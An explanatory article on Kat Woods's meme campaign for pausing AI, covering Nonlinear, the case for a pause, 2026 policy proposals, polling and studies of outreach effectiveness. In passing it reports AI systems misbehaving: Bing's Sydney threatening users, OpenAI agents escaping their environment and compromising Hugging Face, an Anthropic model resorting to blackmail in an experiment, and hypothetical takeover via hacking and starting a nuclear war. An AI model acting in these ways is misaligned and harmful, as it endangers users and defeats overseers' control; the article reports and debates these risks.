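# Kat Woods's social-media campaign on AI risk and the debate over memes

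## Who is Kat Woods, and what is the campaign?

Kat Woods is a charity founder who has worked on vaccination in India, on launching new charities and, since 2021, on the safety of artificial intelligence. Woods runs Nonlinear, a non-profit that funds and starts AI safety projects, and posts short arguments and memes (images, jokes or short formats that people copy, alter and share online) about AI on X, Reddit and other platforms. In these posts, Woods repeatedly calls on companies and governments to slow or pause AI development until someone knows how to do it safely. The posts have annoyed some people who share Woods's fears about AI, and the resulting dispute is about whether jokes and slogans are a good way to tell a mass audience about a danger that has not yet arrived.

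Woods comes out of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the work that does the most good per unit of effort. Many people in EA also read LessWrong, a discussion forum on reasoning and AI risk. According to the LessWrong user seed, the norm there is to explain rather than persuade, so its readers were likely to be unenthusiastic about a campaign that sets out to persuade.

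An existential risk, or x-risk, is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Woods defined it more narrowly in Clearer Thinking's *Concrete actions anyone can take to help improve AI safety* (2024), telling the podcast host Spencer Greenberg that it is the risk that AI kills all humans and all other life on the planet. Greenberg suggested adding a permanent dictatorship. Woods agreed that this would be bad but doubted that much besides death can be permanent.

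An AI pause is a halt, usually by law or agreement, to training AI systems more capable than today's until developers can make them safe. Woods campaigns for one and leaves the design to policymakers, but mentions a cap on the computing power a developer may use to train a new model. PauseAI, a volunteer campaign group that started in 2023, also asks governments for a pause. *Pacing the Frontier*, a 2026 open letter, makes a milder demand, to "pace" AI. In *The Pacing of the Frontier* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the commentator Daniel Eth, who compares pausing to stepping on the brakes and pacing to not strapping a rocket engine to the car.

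### From vaccination to AI safety

Before AI, Woods worked on global poverty. They co-founded Charity Science Health, which aimed to raise vaccination rates in India. According to Clearer Thinking's biography of Woods, it helped vaccinate more than 200,000 children. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, estimated at the time that the charity was about as cost-effective as the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for mosquito nets. Woods also co-founded Charity Entrepreneurship, an incubator that researches promising ideas for charities and helps founders start them. According to SereneDesiree's *I'm Interviewing Kat Woods, EA Powerhouse* (2022), it had launched 18 charities by September 2022.

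Nonlinear was an attempt to do for AI safety what the incubator did for poverty and animal welfare. In the founding announcement of March 2021, *Introducing the Nonlinear Fund*, Woods (2021) described a team of analysts who would collect ideas, compare them systematically in spreadsheets and then pay someone to carry out the best ones. Most grantmakers choose among the projects that apply to them, so an idea that nobody is working on goes unfunded however good it is. Nonlinear planned to issue requests for proposals as well, naming a job and a sum (up to $200,000 in the announcement's example) and waiting for teams to come forward. One early idea was an agency to find personal assistants for leading AI safety researchers.

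None of this was technical research, and readers of the announcement pointed out that neither founder had a background in it. Woods's co-founder, Emerson Spartz, had founded Dose, a digital media company with $35 million in funding, and his biography in the announcement cites a Forbes description of him as "King of Viral Media". Nonlinear therefore had someone who understood online attention from the beginning, but public persuasion was such a small part of the original plan that one commenter, seeing "advocacy" among the organisation's tools, asked whether it meant advocacy to the general public or just posts urging other effective altruists to act.

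The same discussion contains an early form of the later complaint about memes. A commenter worried that a newcomer who came across as naive, slapdash or weird could damage the reputations of other people working on AI risk. Nonlinear replied that a project had been dropped the year before because experts in the area had doubts, even though their arguments had not convinced the person who wanted to launch it. Nonlinear promised to take a similar attitude in future, but added that no project will ever have everyone's approval.

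By December 2023 Nonlinear had received nearly $600,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $250,000 from the Future Fund, according to the EA Forum's entry on the organisation. Its best-known funding project was a response to the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022. FTX's founder had funded the Future Fund, so many AI safety projects lost grants they had been counting on. Nonlinear offered bridging money and, where applicants consented, shared their applications with about 30 other donors. Together they gave out roughly $500,000.

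Woods, Emerson Spartz and Drew Spartz made the arrangement permanent with the Nonlinear Network, which they announced in *Apply to >30 AI safety funders in one application* (2023). An applicant fills in one form, and dozens of funders can read it and get in touch directly. The founders had spoken to donors who wanted to support AI safety but did not know where to find projects. Applicants often knew of only one or two funders and gave up after a single rejection. In a later talk, *Nonlinear Network Information Session*, Woods included "buying time for alignment research" among the Network's concerns. Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what people want, and a pause is also meant to buy time for it.

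In September 2023 Ben Pace, who works for the organisation that runs LessWrong, published allegations by two former Nonlinear workers, under the pseudonyms Alice and Chloe. They said Nonlinear had mistreated them, including over pay and living conditions. Nonlinear disputed the allegations, which remain contested, and published a long rebuttal in December. *Practically a Book Review* describes Woods as the rebuttal's primary author. Woods also acknowledged, in a comment quoted by violet hour, that Nonlinear "made some mistakes".

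### A parable and an open letter

Woods was trying to explain AI risk to people outside the field before the campaign began. In August 2022 they posted "The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf", first on Twitter (now X) and a personal blog, then on LessWrong and the EA Forum. A boy tells his village that there is a 5% chance of a wolf. The villagers run out, find nothing and call him an alarmist. The next day he hears rustling and gives the same warning; some villagers come, and again there is no wolf. On the third day nobody comes, and the wolf eats them all. The moral is that people should expect many false alarms before a catastrophe, and should not take them as strong evidence that it isn't coming. Woods's real-world example is pandemics. H1N1 and SARS did less damage than some had feared, so people concluded that the forecasters were alarmists, and then COVID-19 came.

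The boy's defence is an expected-value calculation. If a false alarm does the village harm *C* and an unanswered wolf does it harm *L*, running out is worthwhile whenever 0.05 × *L* is greater than *C*, meaning the wolf would do more than twenty times the harm of a wasted run. A wolf that eats everyone easily meets that condition. Two quiet days are weak evidence against the boy, because someone whose 5% estimates are exactly right will see two false alarms in a row about 90% of the time (0.95 × 0.95).

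Readers on LessWrong quickly noticed that the villagers do not know whether the boy's 5% is a good estimate. If the true chance were one in a hundred thousand, the first two days would almost certainly have looked the same, so a crank could defend himself with the same arithmetic as a careful forecaster. The villagers need some other reason to believe the number, such as a record of good forecasts or an argument they can check, and the story gives them neither. Another reader pointed out that a village that answers every alarm may lose half its harvest. Both objections also apply to AI, because nobody has a record of predicting human extinction and a pause would have downsides.

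Another comment is more relevant to what Woods did next. Its writer asked why the moral was not that most people do not think statistically, and that anyone giving a warning should plan for that. The boy in the story is right but fails because he talks to the villagers in terms they do not use. The memes look like an answer to this comment, though it would be a stretch to say it led to them.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Know Your Meme, an encyclopedia of online culture, records a burst of tweets about the letter on 28 March, including one by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus that drew more than 6,000 likes in two days. The linguist Emily Bender replied that the letter was "dripping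 with" hype about AI. Within days a Fox News correspondent asked the White House press secretary about extinction. Until then, the case for slowing AI had mostly been an argument among specialists. The letter brought it to a large audience as a demand that fitted into one word, "pause".

Woods turned to public advocacy during this period, though their dated writing shows only roughly when. In September 2022 they co-wrote a LessWrong post offering two reasons why the alignment problem might be closer to a solution than it seemed. In April 2023 they were still writing about funding. By July 2024, in the Clearer Thinking interview, they were saying that humanity was "not even close" to knowing how to build advanced AI safely, and recommending that people give money and time to PauseAI.

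### What the posts look like

That interview is also the closest thing to a first-hand account of the method. Asked what an ordinary person can do, Woods ranked online advocacy near the top, after donating, and defended "slacktivism", the usual insult for political activity that consists of clicking. They asked listeners to say on every social media site that they care about the issue, and to like and share posts by others who do. They also suggested adding the pause emoji to one's profile name. Woods has done this on the EA Forum, so the call for a pause appears beside every comment they leave there, even those about creatine or vegan diets.

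Woods gave no figure in the interview for how often they post. The best evidence is a complaint by the LessWrong user just_browsing, titled *Everywhere I Look, I See Kat Woods*. The user kept seeing Woods's memes across several subreddits (Reddit's topic forums) and counted Woods among the "power users" who were making those forums more alike. This is one person's impression, and just_browsing concedes that there is no easy way to look up what a subreddit's front page used to show. It is still good evidence that Woods posts often.

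A typical meme presents an objection to the idea of AI x-risk and then answers it. A critic and a defender of the memes both describe this format. The critic, just_browsing, took from one example the message that every objection to x-risk is easy to debunk and that anyone still unconvinced must be stupid. They usually accept the facts behind the memes but object to how those facts are presented. The defender, seed, found the memes funny and observed that many of the posts address faulty arguments that lots of people really make, which seed called valid discourse.

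Very little of this appears on LessWrong. The account KatWoods has twenty posts there between August 2022 and September 2025, and none of their titles calls for a pause. Between the rebuttal of December 2023 and the end of June 2025, a period that includes the interview with Greenberg, the account published only one post. That post, from 20 December 2024, is a short notice that OpenAI was giving its new model o3 to outside safety testers before the public, and that readers could apply to be testers. A brief piece in August 2025 discusses whether to start a for-profit AI safety organisation. The longest recent post, from 25 September 2025, argues that people should eat meat even if they hate factory farming. The rest is mostly practical advice, on subjects from impostor syndrome to getting better book recommendations out of ChatGPT. The most likely explanation is that Woods more or less follows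 LessWrong's usual style when writing there and takes the advocacy to other audiences.

The campaign is also easy to confuse with AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes, an X account that has a similar message and is more prominent in the genre. When plex shared a collection of AI safety memes on the EA Forum, most came from that account. *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better* treats the account as a separate effort, alongside PauseAI, and criticises it for jargon and shrillness. Woods appears to distinguish the two as well. A comment almost certainly by Woods, since it refers to Nonlinear as "we", lists AI Safety Memes (the name in the account's handle) among other people's outreach projects and describes its aim as broad appeal. According to the same comment, Nonlinear's own outreach is aimed partly at people who work in machine learning.

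## Why does Woods want AI slowed, and how are the posts meant to help?

Woods wants a temporary pause rather than a permanent ban, and made the case for it to Greenberg in the July 2024 Clearer Thinking interview. Woods does not seem to have published a later version of this case, and some of its examples are now badly out of date.

### The case for waiting

Woods's case for slowing AI begins with how capable it is becoming. In 2024 they said that AI was scoring above 100 on IQ tests, which by that measure made it smarter than about half of humanity, and that it would soon pass nearly everyone. They admitted that its abilities were uneven, since it had read more than any person could but was only about average at unfamiliar problems and might still struggle with tic-tac-toe. These examples date from the GPT-4 era, and the premise is better supported now. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in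 September 2026, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported major gains in science, coding and cybersecurity. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that AI was surpassing human capabilities "in domain after domain".

Woods also argues that nobody knows how to control something smarter than people. As evidence, Woods said in 2024 that companies could not reliably control even systems less clever than their own engineers. Microsoft, for example, had failed to stop its Bing chatbot, Sydney, from threatening users. Better evidence has emerged since. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling "at maximum speed for much longer". According to Axios, OpenAI agents had escaped their intended environment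 the month before and compromised Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Pachocki's claim is narrower than Woods's, because he objects only to scaling at full speed, and Amodei still believes that people can build AI safely.

Greenberg then asked why an AI would harm anyone when companies train these systems to be helpful. Woods answered that an AI could harm people without hating them. Most people like animals, but humans are still causing a mass extinction of other species because they want the land for other uses. To explain how training could fail, Woods pointed to birth control. Evolution gave humans a desire for sex because sex led to children, but humans then invented contraception, which let them satisfy the desire without having children. Similarly, an AI could behave well in training because it had learned a goal that happened to coincide with what its trainers wanted,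 and the difference would appear only later.

The analogy shows that this can happen but not that it will. Evolution could not inspect or correct its products, whereas developers can test and retrain a model. Woods would reply that developers still cannot read a model's goals from its internal workings, and that the extra time is partly for learning how. Woods also worries about misuse, where a dictator or terrorist supplies the bad goal and the AI only has to be competent enough to pursue it.

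Woods's threshold for dangerous AI is the "minimum viable x-risk", meaning the least capable AI, or collection of AIs, that could kill everyone. The term is apparently a play on the start-up phrase "minimum viable product". Woods prefers it to the usual milestones, such as artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work), because a system could be dangerous without reaching them. Woods's example is a dictator who runs a billion copies of an AI that is only as clever as Einstein. Nuclear weapons may already meet the definition, and Woods wishes nobody had built them even though they have not killed everyone. A pause therefore has to start before such a system exists, however well it might behave.

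The concept's main weakness is that nobody can measure that threshold. When Woods listed ways an AI might kill people, including self-replicating nanotechnology and poison in every water supply, Greenberg said it could feel as if they were invoking magic. They then settled on a more ordinary route, in which an AI uses hacking, impersonation and hired people to start a nuclear war. Woods added that someone playing a chess grandmaster knows they will lose without knowing how. But chess players start with the same pieces, while an AI would start with no army or factories, so people disagree about how far intelligence alone would take it.

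From all this Woods concludes that AI should be treated like medicine, with developers proving that a product is safe before they release it.

### Can anyone slow it down?

Woods thinks slowing a technology is easy because nearly all regulation does it, an effect they usually hate. They gave Greenberg three precedents. Societies decided against cloning humans. Nuclear weapons spread slowly and to few countries. Biological weapons still exist, but progress on them slowed and armies have rarely used them.

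Human cloning is the weakest of these, because a country that bans it gives up very little money and no military power. The nuclear case is better, but it mostly shows that governments can keep a weapon from latecomers. The American and Soviet arsenals still grew for decades, and an AI pause needs restraint from the leaders. Woods replies that AI should be easier to contain than the bomb, because North Korea could copy what others had already invented, and if nobody builds the dangerous AI there is nothing to copy. This argument works against North Korea but much less well against China, which is close enough to the leaders to invent such AI itself. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, summarising Amodei, puts China rarely more than six to twelve months behind the American labs.

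Biological weapons are the most awkward precedent. The Soviet Union signed the international ban in 1972, then secretly expanded its programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. Boris Yeltsin admitted to it only in 1992. The treaty had no inspection system that could have caught the cheating. Woods is right that armies have seldom used these weapons, but by the logic of the minimum viable x-risk, building them is what matters. An AI treaty that governments violated as the Soviet Union violated this one would be a failure.

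AI is easier to inspect in one respect, because training a leading model takes a great many specialised chips, and a large data centre is harder to hide than a germ laboratory. Woods mentions capping computing power at the amount used for ChatGPT, and has also suggested chips that someone could switch off remotely if their owner broke the rules. Inspectors would then count chips and check what they were being used for. But researchers keep finding ways to get more out of the same computing power, so a fixed cap would restrict AI less each year, and that research needs far fewer chips than a full training run. In 2024 Woods could present the ChatGPT cap as roughly a freeze at the current level, but today's leading models are far past it.

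Woods expects the first countries to pause to become enforcers, and compares them to Britain, which abolished slavery at home and then worked to end the slave trade elsewhere. She said Britain's motives were partly moral and partly selfish, because it had given up free labour and did not want its competitors to keep the advantage. If the United States and Britain paused, they would press others to join, and each new member would have the same reason to press the rest. This is a good argument about motive, but it leaves out that Britain also had the world's strongest navy and still took decades to do the job. It also explains only why a country would push others after it had paused, and the hard part is getting the first one to pause.

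Woods argues that the rivals are "already on the same side". American companies say they cannot stop because of China, and Woods believes the Chinese government reasons the same way about them, so somebody should bring them all together to talk. Greenberg asked whether they really want everyone to stop, or just don't want anyone else to get ahead. If each side would most like everyone to stop, this is what game theorists call an assurance game, and each will stop once it trusts the other to. If each would rather race alone while its rival stops, this is a prisoner's dilemma, where both have a reason to cheat on any agreement and a promise means little without inspections. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) takes the gloomier view in its title, and reports a growing consensus among AI developers that no single lab is in a position to slow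 down alone.

Leaders' beliefs about the danger of AI can change their incentive to race. Someone who thinks the winner will die along with everyone else has no wish to win. So Woods's optimism about a deal depends on the people negotiating it accepting Woods's account of the risk, or something close to it.

### The 2026 proposals

More than 1,200 employees of leading AI labs signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter in July 2026. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI research. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that the signers want to prepare for a future slowdown but do not ask for one now. They share Woods's wish for more time, but they also say that the tools for pacing the whole field do not exist yet. That is hard to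 reconcile with Woods's view that almost any regulation would be enough.

Amodei goes further than the letter but still rejects a pause, calling it "infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first, that the benefits of AI are great, and that safe development is possible. If Anthropic no longer believed the last of these, he writes, it would stop. He wants a law requiring risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the labs. The law would also impose a waiting period before a much more capable model could help build its successor, and block training or deployment of models past certain capability thresholds unless safety had kept up.

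That last provision is a conditional pause, and it brings Amodei closer to Woods than his language suggests. But Woods would have developers stop until they can show that the next system is safe, while Amodei would have them continue until they reach a threshold they cannot justify crossing. They also differ over whether companies can be trusted to start slowing down on their own. Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has given itself 14. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the gap to the need to balance safety against investors and competitors. Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which is a real sacrifice when rivals are only months away.

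Woods has a partial answer to the concern that slowing AI would delay its benefits. In what they call an "AI harvest", developers could stop pushing for more powerful models and build products with the ones they have. A podcast guest whose views Reed summarises similarly says that society could spend years learning to use existing systems. This answers the worry that a pause would stop economic growth. It is less reassuring to people who hope that a more capable model will find treatments the current ones cannot, as Amodei did when he entered AI.

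The closest match to Woods's position is a 2025 statement from the Future of Life Institute, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Even this ban would not cover a billion AIs as smart as Einstein, because none of them would be superintelligent. Unlike Woods, the AI Futures Project, a research non-profit, gives a date. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes its proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040.

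### Making a majority visible

All of these proposals need governments to act, and Woods's posts are meant to help bring that about. The reasoning behind the posts starts with a problem Woods noticed when they moved from global poverty to AI. A charity for hungry children can appeal to donors' protective instincts with a picture of a hungry child. AI risk has no such picture, since the disaster might be a nuclear war or a cloud of tiny machines. Woods thinks people take the risk less seriously than they should because it is so abstract.

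The rest of the theory depends on people already being worried. Woods told Greenberg that most of the public wants caution and that politicians and companies do not realise it. They compared this to the emperor's new clothes, where everyone can see that the emperor is naked but goes along with the pretence. Someone who posts about AI risk, or likes and shares another person's post, is saying publicly what others privately think. Woods defends "slacktivism" for this reason. A like takes no effort and contains no argument, but it can still help show how many people are worried.

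These ideas suggest different kinds of posts. If the problem is that AI risk feels abstract, a post should make it vivid. If the problem is that nobody knows how many others are worried, a plain "I want this slowed down" would do, and repetition would matter more than wit. The typical Woods meme, which answers an objection to AI x-risk, doesn't fit either purpose very well, because it is meant to persuade doubters. Whether posts do persuade people is a separate empirical question.

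Polls support Woods on the main point. In 2024 Woods could not remember the exact figure and said only that it was well above 50%. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September 2026 survey of 2,140 American adults by the AP-NORC polling centre, in which 64% said AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said too quickly, and the margin of error was 2.9 points. The organisers of the 2025 superintelligence statement also reported 64% agreement with it, against 5% for the status quo, though a campaign's own polling deserves more caution.

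Woods said that most people were "pro-pause or slowing down", but wanting AI slowed is different from wanting it paused. The headline finding of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, another September 2026 poll, was that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Their reasons may also differ from Woods's. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that a 2025 poll by Seismic found existential risk last among the public's AI concerns in every demographic group. A large share of the people Woods hopes to make visible are probably worried about jobs.

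The weaker premise now is that the people in charge do not know the public wants AI slowed. That was plausible in 2024, but by late 2026 pollsters were regularly publishing the figures and the heads of AI companies were calling for a slowdown themselves. President Trump still resisted one. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, attribute his resistance to fear that China would gain an advantage. More likes will not address that fear. Likes are also a worse measure of opinion than a poll, because they come from whoever happened to see the post, and a senator cannot tell which of those people live in their state.

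Posts might still show how many people care enough to act, which a poll does not. A phone call is better evidence of that than a like. Woods also recommends calls, saying that they take about three minutes and that few people make them. A party may also be able to win votes on the issue, since Labow reports that 39% of adults trust neither party to handle AI well.

### "Treat animals the way you would want a superintelligence to treat you"

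Woods told Greenberg that they often say this, and Greenberg called it a new version of the golden rule. It is a good example of how the argument gets shortened to fit into a post. The full reasoning is roughly as follows. Humans are a superintelligence compared with other animals, and they have treated those animals terribly, mostly because they wanted something and did not care much about the harm to the animals. People may soon build a system that is as far beyond them in intelligence as they are beyond a pig. If being smarter does not entitle that system to use people as it likes, it does not entitle people to use pigs that way either.

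The slogan keeps the most vivid part of the comparison, the reversal of roles, along with the idea that indifference is enough to cause harm. It also makes the risk somewhat less abstract, because a factory farm is easier to picture than a misaligned AI.

The slogan leaves out most of the case about AI. It gives no reason to think that a superintelligence is coming soon or that its makers would fail to make it care about people. The comparison with animals cannot supply that reason, because pigs did not design humans and had no chance to test them first. The slogan also leaves out Woods's grimmest point. Woods thinks it is better to be an ant than a pig, since people merely build over ants but need pigs alive, and so an AI that wanted something from humans could be worse than one that ignored them.

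Read literally, the sentence is advice about animals. Some readers will take it as an argument for veganism, although Woods argued in 2025 for eating meat while hating factory farming. Others may think Woods means that an AI will copy how people behave or reward them for kindness, a different theory that Woods did not defend in the interview.

All slogans lose detail. In *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*, Elmore, who founded PauseAI's American branch, argues that "Pause AI" works where an exact description of the policy would only confuse people, and that someone can sincerely support a broad aim while unsure of the mechanism. But "Pause AI" includes the aim, whereas someone could fully agree with Woods's line about animals and share it with friends without having any opinion on whether AI should be slowed.

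## How many people does the campaign reach, and does such outreach change minds?

Searches turned up no dated figures for Woods's followers on X, views of the posts or Reddit karma. The only dated numbers come from two forums where Woods does little campaigning. On the EA Forum, Woods had 4,472 karma (a score based on other users' votes) in January 2025 and 5,207 by May 2026. On LessWrong, Woods had 2,086 karma in October 2025, very little of it from posts about slowing AI. The three highest-scoring posts on Woods's LessWrong profile are the one about eating meat (301 points), the parable of the boy who cried wolf (141) and Nonlinear's rebuttal (104).

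### Why karma misleads

A Reddit total would be hard to interpret even if there were one, because karma is roughly upvotes minus downvotes and so depends on who is still around to vote. just_browsing argues that people who dislike Woods's memes leave the subreddit and people who like them stay. Suppose a subreddit has 1,000 voters, of whom 400 enjoy the memes and 600 don't. If everyone votes, a new meme scores −200. If 500 of the people who dislike the memes then leave, the next one scores +300, although nobody has changed their mind.

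A prolific poster can also change which posts do well in a subreddit. Other users see what is popular and post similar things, and newcomers join because they like what they find. This would explain just_browsing's complaint that power users such as Woods make subreddits more alike. An account's karma adds up over time, so someone who posts a mediocre joke every day can overtake someone who writes one excellent essay a year. High karma would still show that a good number of people enjoy the posts, but not how many others had left the subreddit or whether those who stayed were already worried about AI.

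### What gets views

Michaël Trazzi, who also makes AI safety content, began posting short clips from interviews about AI in the summer of 2025. His funding request, *Grow an AI safety TikTok channel*, reports 1.3 million views on TikTok and YouTube in four weeks. A clip of former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo on fast takeoff, the idea that AI could improve extremely quickly once it does its own research, got 55,000 views. A clip in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, explains that ChatGPT logs might not stay private in a lawsuit got 600,000.

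This suggests that creators have to choose between reach and safety content, but not every clip fits the pattern. A clip about an experiment in which an Anthropic model resorted to blackmail got 176,000 views, more than the 156,000 for one about AI doing all human jobs. Altman also appears in the second most popular of the five clips that Trazzi listed, so his fame may explain some of the difference.

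Having an existing audience seems to matter a great deal. The videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a British non-profit that campaigns on AI x-risk, got just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. One paid collaboration with an established creator got 1.6 million, and an episode of the popular science show SciShow that ControlAI sponsored got 1.8 million. Although ControlAI sponsored the episode, SciShow's Hank Green told the newspaper that he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us".

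The best evidence that presentation matters comes from Drew Spartz, a co-founder of the Nonlinear Network who now runs a YouTube channel called Species. Spartz's video about the blackmail experiment flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail from deep in Anthropic's research paper. It then got 10 million views. Luck with YouTube's recommendations may explain some of the difference, but the video itself was the same. This supports the basic idea behind memes, that presentation can determine whether people look at an argument at all. It also shows why creators who watch their view counts will be tempted to pick the most frightening word that is still accurate.

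### What is a view worth?

Abramovitch and Austin Chen (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, tried to compare channels by how much useful attention each gets for a dollar. Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute:

views × video length × share watched × *Qa* × *Qf* × *Qm*

*Qa* is the quality of the audience, set at 1 for a person chosen at random from the world and higher for people with more influence. *Qf* is how well the video gets its message across, compared with an average video by Robert Miles, an early AI safety YouTuber. *Qm* is how closely the message matches what the evaluator wants said, on a scale from −1 to 1. Dividing the result by the cost of the videos, including unpaid time, gives a score per dollar.

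A commenter, William Kiely, estimated the viewing time per dollar for *Writing Doom*, a 27-minute short film with 507,000 views. If the average viewer watched a third of it, the total is 507,000 × 27 × ⅓ = 4,563,000 viewer-minutes. Kiely did not know what the film had cost, so he used the $20,000 prize it won, which gives 228 viewer-minutes per dollar. If the audience rates a 4, the message gets across half as well as in a Miles video, and the evaluator fully agrees with it, the score doubles to 456 (228 × 4 × ½ × 1). If the evaluator cared only half as much for the message, the score would be 228 again.

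Abramovitch and Chen use "pause AI" as an example of a message that someone might count at half value because they would rather tell viewers to take up careers in AI safety. Woods would presumably value it much more highly. Two donors could therefore agree on every fact about Woods's audience and still differ by a factor of two on what the campaign is worth.

Austin and Abramovitch estimate that good AI safety channels get 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar. A Super Bowl advertisement would get about 24, even after a generous adjustment for its American audience.

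If people look at a meme for five seconds, it needs about 55 million views to match the film's total minutes. It does much better per dollar because it costs almost nothing to make. If making it takes half an hour of somebody's time, worth $25, it needs only about 68,000 views to equal the film's 228 minutes per dollar, before any adjustment for quality. A popular post can get that many views, but without view counts for Woods's posts, nobody can say how often they do.

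The study's inputs are also unreliable. Abramovitch and Chen gave Trazzi's TikTok account a score of 18. Trazzi replied that they had the viewing time wrong by an order of magnitude and the cost wrong by a factor of three, and calculated a score of 389. Abramovitch accepted that the data might contain errors but defended the cost estimate, arguing that Trazzi had left out weeks of unpaid work. Miles said that the study overestimated his funding and missed his most-watched videos, which are on another channel, and that together these errors understated his cost-effectiveness at least twelvefold. Abramovitch and Chen called their work a first attempt and asked for corrections, but rankings that corrections could change this much are a poor basis for deciding whether short posts work better than long videos.

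The choice of unit may matter even more. When Michael Dickens re-ranked the channels by views per dollar, Trazzi's TikTok account came first with 217, six times as many as the runner-up. Jeff Kaufman pointed out that measuring by minutes favours long videos almost automatically. He would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch an hour-long one, since the most important points come first. Abramovitch was unsure about that trade-off but thought people rarely act on something they watched for under a minute.

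Drew Spartz, a former collaborator of Woods, offered advertising rates as a more objective test. Advertisers pay roughly 10 to 100 times less for a view of a short video than for a view of a long one, and Spartz decided against making shorts because their creators "have very little ability to influence their audience". This reasoning also counts against Woods's memes, which are even shorter. But advertisers pay for views in order to sell things. If the aim is to make public worry about AI visible, readers only have to press "like", and advertising rates are weak evidence of whether memes get them to do so.

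### Recruits or voters?

*Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* objects that viewer-minutes are the wrong measure if the goal is to get people to act. Some people who train AI safety creators go further and tell them to stop chasing views. They argue that a worried viewer who does nothing has not reduced the risk, so creators should count how many people follow a link to a course, a donation page or a protest. For example, a joke with a million views that sends one viewer in 10,000 to a course would produce 100 students, while a dry explainer with 50,000 views that sends one in 100 would produce 500. On this view, a short post does the most good when it moves someone off social media to a place where they will think about AI for hours.

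According to Trazzi's own figures, the most popular TikTok had 1.4 million views. About 217,000 people watched it to the end, and 11,000 (less than 1% of views) followed the account, which is a much smaller step than changing careers.

Trazzi's funding request named Alice Blair, who had left MIT to work at the Center for AI Safety, as the kind of person TikTok might reach. Blair replied that they had never used TikTok, had been reading LessWrong well before they heard of TikTok, and that many of the most driven people avoid such platforms. Trazzi answered that his viewers were mostly over 24 and from rich countries, and that people usually need to encounter these ideas several times before they act. A post could therefore be useful even if it isn't what finally persuades someone. This is plausible, but it makes a post's effect nearly impossible to measure, because a click is credited to whatever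 the person saw last.

Much of what Woods is trying to do shouldn't be judged by recruitment, because a government deciding whether to slow AI will care about voters, and hardly any voters will take a 25-hour course. One commenter on Trazzi's project guessed that 10,000 people who would consider AI safety when voting might be worth about as much as one extra person working on it full time. If that is roughly right, reaching a large audience can be worthwhile even if most of them engage only briefly.

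But those voters need to know what to ask for. Another complaint is that much AI safety content makes no political request and ends with a newsletter sign-up or nothing at all. Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us*, a report on a training programme for influencers, describes a deeper aim of developing creators whom niche audiences trust, which could take years to affect a vote. The complaint applies less to Woods than to most, because they openly call for a pause and recommend phoning politicians. It still applies to the memes that only answer an objection, and to the line about treating animals well. There is no count of the calls, donations or PauseAI members the posts have produced.

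### Experiments on AI-risk messages

Several experiments show that people become more worried about AI shortly after reading or watching something about its dangers. The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that tries to raise public awareness, surveyed Americans and Dutch people before and after they saw a media item, such as a video of Elon Musk's warnings. *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication* reports that awareness rose, but the proportion who wanted the military involved in AI development did not. This is mildly reassuring for people who worry that frightening the public about AI will increase support for military control of it.

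A follow-up, *AI X-risk in the News*, found a gain in awareness of 52% for an item from The Economist, 48% for items from CNN, CNBC and Time, and about 30% for Fox News. More than 80% of participants had some trust in the outlets that did best, so trust in the source may explain the difference, but the items also differed in content. If trust does matter, an anonymous-looking image on Reddit is at a disadvantage, though one shared by a friend may not be.

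The obvious problem with these surveys is that someone who has just watched a video about AI killing everyone will naturally mention AI when asked what might cause extinction. The Observatory's founder, Otto, wrote in a comment on the YouTube study that an average of 22% of people lastingly changed their minds, which would be impressive for a single article. Otto then estimated that the group's media work had converted about 1.8 million people. That estimate assumes that ordinary readers respond as survey participants do, but participants are asked to read the article, and subscribers may skip it. Otto also admits that the view counts, based mostly on circulation, may be too high.

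Noah Wilson ran a smaller pilot with 100 Americans, 20 of them friends and family. Each spent about three minutes reading one of four short texts. Afterward, 79% said the text had made them more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 81% said it had made them more supportive of regulation. The pilot had no control group reading an unrelated text, and people asked whether a text has affected them may well say yes to be polite, especially if they know the person asking.

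Wilson also reports an effect size (Cohen's *f*) of 0.228 for concern and mistakenly describes it as a moderate impact. Cohen's *f* here measures how much the four texts differed from one another, and those differences were not statistically significant (*p* = 0.179). It would be zero if all four texts had alarmed readers greatly but equally. A story about gradually losing control to AI scored highest and an explanation of how AI pursues goals scored lowest, a difference that may be worth testing in a larger sample.

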